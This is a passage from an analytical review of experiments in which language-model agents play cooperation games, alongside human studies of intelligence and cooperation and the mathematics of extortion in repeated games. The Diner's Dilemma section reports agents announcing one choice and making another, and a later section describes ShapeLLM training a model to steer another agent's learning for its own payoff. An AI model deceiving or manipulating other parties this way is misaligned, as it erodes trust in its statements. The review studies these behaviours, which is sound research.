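| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 37% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each of the others. Most of Claude's lead therefore came from eating apples at the right moment rather than from having more apples to eat. The other models had learned roughly as many of the apples' values as Claude had but made less use of them. Waiting for the right moment is also easier when the other four team members wait too.

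Even Claude's copies gave up on saving apples. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded in their notes that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because the others would take them.

### One agent of each model

Guo and colleagues then put the five models in the table into one group, with one agent each. In the river game, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The group as a whole collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's.

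Claude's agent had help, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good is a little too strong. The agent wrote in one note that three of the other four agents were turning dark waste lighter, and that its own best role was clearing the lightest waste. In the measure used for same-model groups, only the shot that turns waste into water counts as cleaning. If Guo and colleagues counted the mixed group's cleaning the same way, an agent that specialises in that last shot gets credit for work that others began, and Claude's share of the cleaning overstates its share of the labour.

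Differences in ability may also explain part of the uneven division. In its own team, DeepSeek spent 3.4 steps making tools for every cell it cleaned or lightened, about twice Claude's 1.6, so it gave up more apples to clean. The same explanation doesn't fit GPT-6-Sol, which needed only 1.4 steps, fewer than Claude, but whose copies still cleaned less as the trials went on.

Having one Claude agent in the orchard group made very little difference. The mixed group stripped the trees as fast as teams of the other four models did, and Claude's return fell to its rivals' level. "Apples held back mostly go to others," the Claude agent wrote in one run. It still picked apples when they were worth most, but it stopped leaving any to regrow. Each of its apples was presumably still worth more than a rival's, so it must have ended up with fewer.

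Agents in the orchard can fire a beam that sends another agent back to its starting point and freezes it for 12 steps of a 400-step trial. Claude's agent tried this on a rival that was stripping the patches and noted that one or two hits did not stop it. The penalty is small, and the agent that fires gains no points from it.

### Why one agent can clean a river but not save an orchard

One willing agent can be enough to clean the river, because agents that stay away can't undo its work. In the orchard, an agent can eat the apples that another left, so nearly everyone has to hold back.

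Guo and colleagues tested how this affects incentives by filling all five seats with GPT-6-Luna and telling some agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. They varied the number of cooperative agents from none to five. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones whatever the others did. In the river game, an agent playing with four cooperators also did better by being selfish. But a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a group with no cooperators, because without cleaning there are hardly any apples.

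In the river game, Claude's agent may have cleaned out of generosity, or because it worked out sooner than the others that it would go hungry otherwise. Even an agent that cared only about its own apples would have a reason to clean if it saw that the others weren't doing enough. In the orchard, a selfish agent has no such reason to hold back when others don't, and there Claude's agent stopped holding back. Its behaviour in both games therefore fits self-interest combined with good planning, though it doesn't rule out some generosity.

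These results come from three runs per game with a single mix of models. Because the group had five different models, nobody can tell which partner led Claude to clean more or to eat faster. The models also had different reasoning settings, and DeepSeek's thinking mode was off. Testing one Claude agent with four copies of a single other model would give a clearer answer.

### Splitting the bill

Unlike the agents in the apple games, those in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can talk to each other. Each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces in turn what it will do, and then makes its choice, which can differ from what it announced. Five agents play ten rounds and see the results after each. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They tested groups made up of a single model and groups that included one or two agents of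 a second model, and ran each combination 20 times.

Shi and colleagues found the strongest exploitation in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 of the extra $6, for a net gain of $3.80. Each of the other four diners also pays $1.20 more and gets nothing for it.

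| Orders | Each cheap diner | Each expensive diner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cheap | 3.00 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | – | 2.00 |

Llama agents earned the most when each model was grouped with its own copies, but a single Llama agent earned less than the other agents in mixed groups. Among their own copies, Llama agents ordered the cheap option almost every time and earned 2.99 each, while GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive option and earned 2.00. When one Llama agent was grouped with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62.

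The payoffs show what the agents ordered. All five split the bill equally, so their payoffs can differ only because of the dishes they order. An expensive dish is worth $5 more than a cheap one, so a gap of 2.60 means that the Claude agents ordered expensive 52 percentage points more often than Llama did. If they ordered expensive every time and Llama ordered cheap 52% of the time, Llama would earn 0.02 and each Claude agent 2.62, exactly as observed. Llama ordered cheap almost always among copies of itself and only about half the time here, so it did adapt to the group, but not enough to earn as much as the Claude agents.

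### Did Llama believe what the others announced?

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the models treat announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and cooperates when the others say they will order the cheap option. Claude and GPT treat announcements as cheap talk, meaning messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs, and order the expensive option whatever the others say.

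The detailed results don't fit this well, especially for Claude. In the groups with one Llama, the Claude agents had a deception rate of 14%, compared with 79% for GPT agents in the same position. Since the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive option, they must usually have announced it. Yet Llama lost more to the Claude agents than to the GPT agents.

Llama's behaviour among its copies supports the same conclusion. Those agents cooperated even though they rated each other's trustworthiness barely above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. They broke their announcements in 98% of cases, mostly by announcing an expensive dish and then ordering a cheap one.

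Shi and colleagues also measured how often one model's choices matched what the other model had announced. Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time. Llama should have had the higher score if it followed announcements and Claude ignored them.

A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order cheap, and bad experiences only partly correct this, while Claude and GPT tend to order expensive. Trust would then explain little or none of the gap. The trust explanation remains more plausible for the GPT groups, where the announcements really were misleading.

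When Llama announced last instead of first, it did even worse, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that more information hurts an agent that trusts what it hears. But announcing last gives an agent no extra information for its final choice, because every agent sees all the announcements before making that choice.

One result went in the opposite direction. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPTs only 1.53. To produce those payoffs, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap option about nine times out of ten, although they never did so in groups made up only of GPT agents. Adding a second Llama may have completely changed their behaviour, but a mislabelled condition would produce the same figures, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result until someone replicates it.

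### When a payoff gap does no harm

Shi and colleagues also tested five other games:

- In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the agents go and −5 otherwise, and staying home pays 0.
- In the fishing game, each agent catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, all get −5.
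- In the public goods game, each agent has 5 tokens and the pot grows by half.
- In the weakest-link game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own.

The next table gives the largest payoff gap in each game when one agent of one model joined four agents of another. The last two columns show the lower-earning model's payoff in that group and its payoff among its own copies.

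| Game | Largest gap | Who earned more | Lower earner, mixed group | Lower earner, own copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Farol Bar | 8.51 | One Claude over four Llamas | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Diner's Dilemma | 4.49 | One GPT over four Llamas | 1.82 | 2.99 |
| Fishing | 1.85 | One GPT over four Llamas | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 0.62 | Four Claudes over one Llama | −0.71 | −0.38 |
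| Public goods | 0.39 | One GPT over four Claudes | 5.25 | 5.59 |
| Weakest link | 0.38 | Four GPTs over one Llama | −0.06 | 2.44 |

The gaps are small in the public goods and weakest-link games and fairly small in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in the El Farol game as minimal, but the largest gap in their full results is in that game.

That gap does not hurt the Llama agents, though, because they nearly always stay home. A lone Claude agent can go to an almost empty bar and collect 10, while the Llamas get the 0 they would have got anyway. Similarly, in the fishing game, four Llamas take about 2 fish each, so a GPT agent can take nearly 4 without endangering the lake. The Diner's Dilemma is the only game in which the higher earner's choice takes a substantial amount directly from the others.

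The weakest-link game shows the opposite pattern, with a tiny payoff gap between the models but a large loss from mixing them. Llama agents earned 2.44 when grouped with each other, but a Llama agent grouped with four GPT agents earned nothing. Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so the GPT agents' low effort hurt all five agents. An experimenter who looked only at the payoff gap would conclude that mixing the two models hardly mattered.

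In the public goods game, the gap is small mainly because the models contributed little that others could exploit. In a group of copies of one model, an agent's payoff can range from 5 tokens when nobody contributes to 7.5 when everybody contributes everything. All three models earned between 5.15 and 5.59 tokens in such groups, which corresponds to average contributions of roughly 0.3 to 1.2 tokens out of 5.

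### Strong and weak models in one fishery

Llama placed cheap orders less often when grouped with other models, so models can affect one another's behavior. Curvo and colleagues looked for such an effect in mixed groups playing a fishery game, where the fish left in the lake double each month. In groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3 agents, each agent catches about 10 tons a month and the fish last the full year. When all the agents are GPT-4o-mini, each takes 20 tons in the first month, which empties the lake.

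Agents in this game catch fish before they talk for the first time, so discussion can't influence the first harvest. If each model takes its usual amount, the mix of models determines how much fish is left when the conversation begins. The table compares this calculated stock with the survival times that Curvo and colleagues observed.

| Group | Stock at the start of month two (calculated) | Average survival, months |
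| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 40 tons | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 20 tons | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 3.7 |

The group of three and two averaged 6.3 months, but its runs varied widely. One lasted the whole year, and the other two ended after three and four months.

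Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weak ones to behave sustainably. In the conversation they print, a DeepSeek agent points out that a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke caught more than the rest, and proposes a limit of 10 tons each. Luke, who had caught 20 tons, agrees to the limit if everyone else keeps to it.

Survival for twelve months doesn't prove that this worked. With 80 tons of fish in the lake, the group can take 40 and the stock will be back at 80 the next month. So even if the one GPT-4o-mini agent had ignored the talk and kept taking 20 tons a month, the four DeepSeek agents could have kept the fish from running out by cutting their own monthly catch to 5 tons each. The group would have caught 500 tons over the year, close to the 480 it actually caught.

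The equality score shows that the GPT-4o-mini agent did cut its catch. Equality would have been about 72% if the agent had kept taking 20 tons while the others made room for it, and about 98% if it had taken 10 tons too many in the first month and then fished like the others. Curvo and colleagues measured 97.9%.

It is less clear that DeepSeek's example or arguments made the difference. Groups of GPT-4o-mini copies empty the lake before their first conversation, so there is no record of what they would do after talking to one another or seeing the lake shrink. When the prompt stated how much the group could safely take, GPT-4o-mini copies kept the lake going for all twelve months. DeepSeek may have simply supplied that number and, by fishing moderately at first, left enough fish for a second month. A simple test would be to let five GPT-4o-mini agents talk before their first catch.

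### Influence without survival

In groups made up only of copies of itself, GPT-4-turbo took exactly the maximum sustainable catch every month. When it shared a lake with GPT-4o-mini, the lake failed after 3.7 months on average, even though GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch there too.

A limit of 10 tons each is right for a full lake but too high for an overfished one. If the five agents catch 60 tons in the first month, they start the second with 80. Taking 10 tons each then leaves 30, which double to 60. Taking 10 each again leaves 10, which double to 20, and in the fourth month the agents empty the lake while still keeping to their agreement. This is close to what happened, although confirming that the GPT-4-turbo agents followed this rule would require the monthly catches.

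The same calculation for three DeepSeek and two GPT-4o-mini agents predicts a collapse in the third month, and two of the three runs ended at about that time. To survive, the agents had to agree on a catch of less than 10 tons. Curvo and colleagues report that the DeepSeek agents caught less than usual when this was needed to prevent a collapse. The stronger model's ability to adjust its catch therefore mattered as much as its influence on the weaker model.

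In groups with more GPT-4o-mini agents, the first harvest left so few fish that the DeepSeek agents would have had to persuade every GPT-4o-mini agent to fish sustainably right away. A group of two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, for example, would start the second month with 40 tons and could safely take 20, or 4 each. A failure in such a group is therefore weak evidence about whether the weaker model was open to persuasion.

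The weaker model did not cause DeepSeek to overfish in any of these groups. This differs from the public goods games of Li and Shirado, in which GPT-4o contributed less over time when playing with o1. The agents in those games could not talk, so a contributor could respond to a free-rider only by giving less.

### Models that barely respond to risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, are more sceptical that models adjust to their situation. Their game comes from research on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with a probability they know in advance.

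A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everybody contributes it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps on average 40 units multiplied by the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 10%, each player keeps 36 on average if nobody contributes.

Five models from five companies played this game with copies of themselves, with scripted partners and with each other. The table gives the average total contribution per agent.

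| Model | Copies, no risk | Copies, risk of 10% or 90% | Partners who always give 0 | Partners who always give 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

In groups of copies of the same model, four of the models contributed about a fair share at every risk level above zero, and Grok contributed nearly everything it had. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, even though a contribution then protects nothing and loses money. When asked separately, three of the models usually identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they still contributed the same amount at low and high risk.

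The last two columns make the paper's title look too strong. With these scripted partners, the best choice is always to give nothing, since the pool either can't reach 120 or gets there without help. No model did that, but three gave much less than usual. Four of the models adapted to their partners but hardly at all to the risk. Huynh and colleagues found that partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in these models' contributions beside scripted partners, and risk for at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type.

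The adaptation was often crude. Qwen gave more to partners who gave nothing than to partners who gave everything. It gave about 12 of its 30 units after the group could no longer reach the target. The prompt doesn't display the running total, so some of what looks like stubbornness may be a failure to add up the contributions so far.

The prompt also accounts for part of the generosity. The basic version states that the group "must" reach the target but gives the player no goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, though Grok still gave 36.7. They used only the basic prompt in the games with scripted partners and mixed groups, so nobody knows how agents with a clearly stated goal would treat one another.

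These results don't contradict the change Curvo and colleagues saw in the fishery. GPT-4o-mini changed after it agreed to do what another agent told it, whereas the players in the climate game see only numbers. A model may follow a clear proposal even if it is poor at working out the right response from its partners' past contributions.

### How one agent can decide the outcome

Huynh and colleagues tested six-player groups made up of two models, with one to five copies of each. The results depended heavily on the way Qwen plays, which is to contribute 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Qwen copies therefore almost always miss the target, despite contributing nearly all of the units needed.

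Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. If each Gemini agent gives only its fair share of 20 units, Qwen's 18 units bring the total to 118, two short of the target. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent usually reached the target because Claude tends to give slightly more than its share.

Qwen's agent gained almost nothing by withholding one more payment of 2 units. At a risk of 90%, its expected payoff is 2.2 units, compared with 2 for each Gemini agent. If it had made the payment, every agent would have had 20. Calling this exploitation would be a mistake, since the agent that caused the loss lost nearly as much as the others.

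Gemini could hardly have adapted in time, either, because Qwen behaves exactly like a reliable partner until the last round, and the agents choose their final contributions simultaneously. The only protection within a single game would have been to contribute slightly more than necessary.

A single agent can also rescue a group. Five Qwen agents contribute about 90 units in total, so a Grok agent that gives 35 takes the pool past 120 without any change in Qwen's behavior. Groups of this kind succeeded in most games. As with the river, one heavy contributor is enough, but it ends up poorer than the rest of the group. Grok would be left with about 5 units and each Qwen agent with 22.

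Other models benefited from Grok's generosity. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average, and it gave less from the start. Claude and Gemini also contributed less than a fair share, mainly because they stopped once the pool had reached the target, which does the group no harm. Only Luna was clearly leaving others to fill the pool.

Users would learn little about how an agent will do in such groups by testing it with copies of itself. Gemini and Grok look equally good in that test because both reached the target every time. In mixed groups, Gemini contributed exactly its fair share, which left no margin when a partner contributed two units too little. Grok usually contributed more than its share, which protected its partners but left it with less.

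## Repeated games between players of unequal foresight

Qwen's agent stopped contributing in the last round of the climate game, so nobody could respond. Players who expect to meet again can respond by basing each move on what the other did before, and a more intelligent player should be better at this. It can follow its plan with fewer mistakes, see that giving up a small gain now brings more later, and predict how the other will react. The first two abilities tend to benefit both players, but a player might also use its predictions to take more than an equal share.

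Experiments on people have mostly found that less intelligent players earn more when they play with more intelligent ones, who earn slightly less. A mathematical result from 2012 shows that one player can exploit another indefinitely, though doing so takes less intelligence than one might expect. There is still little evidence on either point for language models.

### Intelligence and cooperation among people

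In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students at a British university a reasoning test in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later, the students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in separate sessions for high and low scorers.

If both players cooperated, each got 48 units, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, each player got a new partner.

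Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, then never cooperates again. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 units on average, while defecting from the start earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting gains 2 units in the first round and loses 23 in each later one, so a player has to look only one round ahead to see that it loses more than it gains.

The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. According to the study's 2017 working paper, cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the higher-scoring students and stayed near 40% among the others.

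Other results count against the possibility that the higher-scoring students simply liked cooperating more. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Cooperation is riskier in that version. A player who opens with cooperation against a constant defector loses 13 units, so doing so is worthwhile only if enough partners reciprocate. With the payoffs above, at least 16% of partners must reciprocate when the chance of continuing is 75%, and at least 38% when it is 50%.

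The groups also cooperated equally well in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by abandoning a cooperating partner. Intelligence mattered when defecting brought a small immediate gain but a larger later loss. In those games, lower-scoring students more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, where people can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

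They also grouped other students by personality. More agreeable students cooperated more at the start, but the difference faded with experience, whereas intelligence affected how much students cooperated by the end. Language models may differ from people, since an agent that keeps no memory between matches can't learn from earlier ones.

### Who gained and who lost from mixing

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, repeated the game with 214 people in Heidelberg. About half played in sessions separated by IQ score, and the rest played in mixed sessions. Measured IQ ranged from 76 to 106 in the lower group and from 102 to 127 in the higher one. The players didn't know how the experimenters had formed the sessions.

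Over the first 20 matches, people in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated 22 percentage points less often than people in the mixed sessions and earned 5.6 units less per round. People in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated 10 points more often than those in the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 units more. In later matches, the lower-scoring sessions remained just as far behind, while the higher-scoring sessions' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

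Mixing therefore raised average earnings, and the gains went to the lower-scoring players. The higher-scoring players lost mainly because they met more partners who defected or made mistakes. In the 2019 study, too, the two groups' earnings in mixed sessions converged over time, which makes it unlikely that the higher scorers were steadily taking money from the lower scorers.

Proto and colleagues estimated which strategy each person was following and how often that person departed from it. They distinguished choosing the wrong action from losing track of the plan, for example by forgetting that the partner had just defected.

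| Players | Always defecting fits best | Wrong action | Lost track of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-scoring, separate | 6.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Higher-scoring, mixed | 8.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Lower-scoring, mixed | 13.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Lower-scoring, separate | 29.0% | 7.1% | 2.7% |

Even small error rates add up over repeated rounds. If errors are independent, two higher-scoring players finish a four-round match without an error about 73% of the time, compared with 47% for two lower-scoring players. Each error can set off retaliation, so players that would otherwise cooperate may end up defecting.

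Errors also affect which strategies survive. Proto and colleagues model a population in which people choose among always defecting, cooperating until the first defection, and tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move), and switch to whichever earns more. If players lose track of their plans half the time, a player's move no longer affects what the partner does next, so nobody gains by cooperating and only constant defection survives. At lower error rates all three strategies can persist, but the harsher ones become more common as errors increase.

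The behaviour of the higher-scoring players fits this model. After a partner defected, they were less likely to keep cooperating in mixed sessions than similar players were in separate sessions. Lower-scoring players responded to defection similarly in both settings but made fewer errors in mixed sessions. Harsher partners may have forced them to pay attention, but this is a guess because the experimenters didn't control how harshly anyone played.

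The experimenters couldn't assign intelligence to people, so some other factor that correlates with high test scores may explain part of the difference between the separate groups. The comparison between mixed and separate sessions is less affected by this problem, because it compares similar people who had different partners.

The results might also change if players knew whom they were facing. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. It also tested the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred.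 A language-model agent might also behave differently towards a weaker model if it knows that the model is weaker.

### How one player can extort another

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force an unequal split on another in an indefinitely repeated game. In their standard example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The extortioner can ensure that, on average over a long match,

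(own payoff − 1) = χ × (other's payoff − 1)

where χ is the extortion factor. Since 1 is what each gets from mutual defection, an extortioner with a factor of 3 gains three times as much from the relationship as the other player does.

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson call such strategies "zero-determinant" because they derive the result from a determinant that the extortioner can set to zero. A simpler argument gives the same result.

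Over a long match, the extortioner's rate of cooperation settles at some average. After each round, its probability of cooperating moves to one of the four chosen values, from 1 if it just cooperated or from 0 if it just defected. These changes must average zero over the match whatever the other player does, because otherwise the rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling.

The extortioner can use this by making every change proportional to a combination of payoffs that it wants to average zero. For a factor of 3, that combination is (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1). Dividing it by 26 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1, though any divisor of at least 13 would also work.

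| Previous round | Extortioner's and other's payoffs | Combination | Divided by 26 | Chance of cooperating next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column has to average zero over the match, so the third does too, and that is the relation the extortioner wanted.

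Against a victim who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the victim always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good and both earn 1 per round. Always cooperating is therefore the victim's best response, even though the extortioner gains three units for every extra unit the victim earns.

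A greedier extortioner leaves its victim less reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 4.33, while the victim's approaches 1, the payoff it could get by defecting. With a factor of 1, the formula gives both players equal payoffs, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that satisfy it.

Press and Dyson also proved that a victim gains nothing by remembering more of the match than the extortioner does. The extortioner doesn't have to be clever during play either, since a short program can store four probabilities and pick among them. Extortion depends on knowing that such a strategy exists and sticking to it.

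### What the victim gains by modelling its opponent

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score without considering what its opponent is trying to do. In their simulations, such a player always ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner, though they did not prove that every such player must. With an extortion factor of 5, the extortioner then scored 3.94 and the victim 1.59.

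The second kind of player has a theory of mind, meaning here that it sees its opponent as able to change strategy in response to its actions. It can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. With an extortion factor of 3, a victim that switches from full cooperation to constant defection loses 0.91 per round, while the extortioner loses 2.73, so the victim has some bargaining power. This resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

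Refusing extortion works only if the extortioner notices and changes its strategy in response. If it has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", the victim can only hurt itself by resisting. A victim with more foresight may therefore recognise the extortion and still be unable to escape it within the match.

### Why extortioners do poorly in populations

When two extortioners meet, each demands a gain three times the other's. Both demands can be met only if both gains are zero, so each player earns the baseline payoff of 1 per round.

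A generous strategy uses the same mathematics but measures both payoffs against the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. It enforces (own payoff − 3) = 3 × (other's payoff − 3), so when cooperation falls short, the generous player loses three times as much as the other player. Solving the two players' equations together gives the long-run payoffs below. Each row shows what that kind of player earns.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player | Against a constant defector |
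| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Generous player | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Constant defector | 1.00 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

An extortioner beats a generous player 2.50 to 1.50 when the two meet, but the generous strategy still spreads in a population that consists only of these two kinds. An extortioner in a generous population earns 2.50 while everyone else earns about 3, so others have no reason to copy it. Extortioners earn only about 1 from each other, which is less than the 1.50 that a generous player earns among them.

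A generous player does badly among constant defectors, but an extortioner does no worse than they do. Extortioners can therefore become common there by chance, and generous players can then spread among them. *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found that in reasonably large populations, extortion helped cooperation get started but did not itself last. *From Extortion to Generosity, Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) considered a much wider range of strategies and found that evolution favours generous ones except in very small populations.

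Extortioners would do better if they could recognise and spare one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found an exception. When two separate populations play against each other, extortion can persist, and it benefits the side that adapts more slowly because, much as in a single match, the faster side learns to accept the slower side's terms.

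### How many steps ahead language models reason

To extort or resist extortion deliberately, a language model would have to predict how its opponent will respond. Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of such reasoning they take. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

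Teo tested this in the 2026 working draft with a beauty contest, as well as the public goods game. In a beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a level 0 player names 50, a level 1 player names about 33, a level 2 player about 22 and a level 3 player about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People average about 37 on their first try.

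Larger Qwen 2.5 models generally named lower numbers, but the 3-billion-parameter model and the largest, with 32 billion, were exceptions. The largest named 44.4 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. That is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but it is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may instead have taken two steps from 100.

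In the public goods game, Teo told each model what the others contributed on average and asked how much it would contribute. For every extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo takes this as a second sign that larger models reason more deeply.

The slope of a model's contributions against the others' contributions probably doesn't measure how many steps ahead it reasons. Free-riding always gives the highest payoff in this game, so a selfish player at level 1 or above should contribute nothing. A model that matches the others' contributions is showing conditional cooperation, which is part of its behavioural profile, although following that rule may require some capability.

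Teo's more interesting finding is that the models changed little over a game. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, yet it almost never cut its contribution in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

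Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response that suits the type of game and keep to it, without reasoning about each round. The results are consistent with this, but a model with a general tendency to contribute would also keep giving in the last round. The tests also covered only one older family of fairly small models. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso (2026) in which models did defect in the last round, so stronger models probably don't behave this way.

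An agent that always cooperates is easier to exploit than any of Press and Dyson's victims. A constant defector earns 5 per round against it, more than the 3.73 an extortioner would get. An extortioner defects only some of the time because its victim would otherwise stop cooperating, but a player whose opponent never adapts can defect every round without having to predict anything.

### Training a model to influence how another learns

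*Opponent shaping* is a technique from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. An ordinary learner improves its own play and treats the other player as part of the environment. A shaper considers how its actions change what the other player learns, and tries to steer that learning. It resembles an extortioner facing an evolutionary player, except that the shaper finds its strategy by training rather than by solving an equation.

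*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended this technique to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, the shaping agent steered the other agent's learning towards outcomes that maximised the shaping agent's payoff. In a repeated stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping helped the two agents coordinate on outcomes good for both. Shaping can therefore help or harm the other agent, depending on the game.

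The experiment shows that language-model agents can learn to exploit another agent's learning. It does not show that stronger models do this to weaker ones, because the shaper's advantage comes from what its training takes into account rather than from general capability. Such shaping also requires an opponent that is still learning. A deployed model with fixed weights can adapt only through the history in its prompt, and Teo's small models adapted little in this way.

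None of the other language-model experiments discussed so far shows a stronger model extorting a weaker one either. Plain defection explains o1's lead over GPT-4o in the public goods game. Together with some misleading announcements, it also explains Llama's losses in the Diner's Dilemma.

To show extortion, an experimenter would have to pair the stronger model with partners that cooperate at different rates. As a partner cooperated more, an extortioner's payoff would always rise by more than the partner's, and the extortioner would stop cooperating with a partner that always defected. The experimenter would also need to swap in a model of equal ability with the same tendencies, because a weak model that follows the four probabilities in the table can extort a strong one just as well.

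## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

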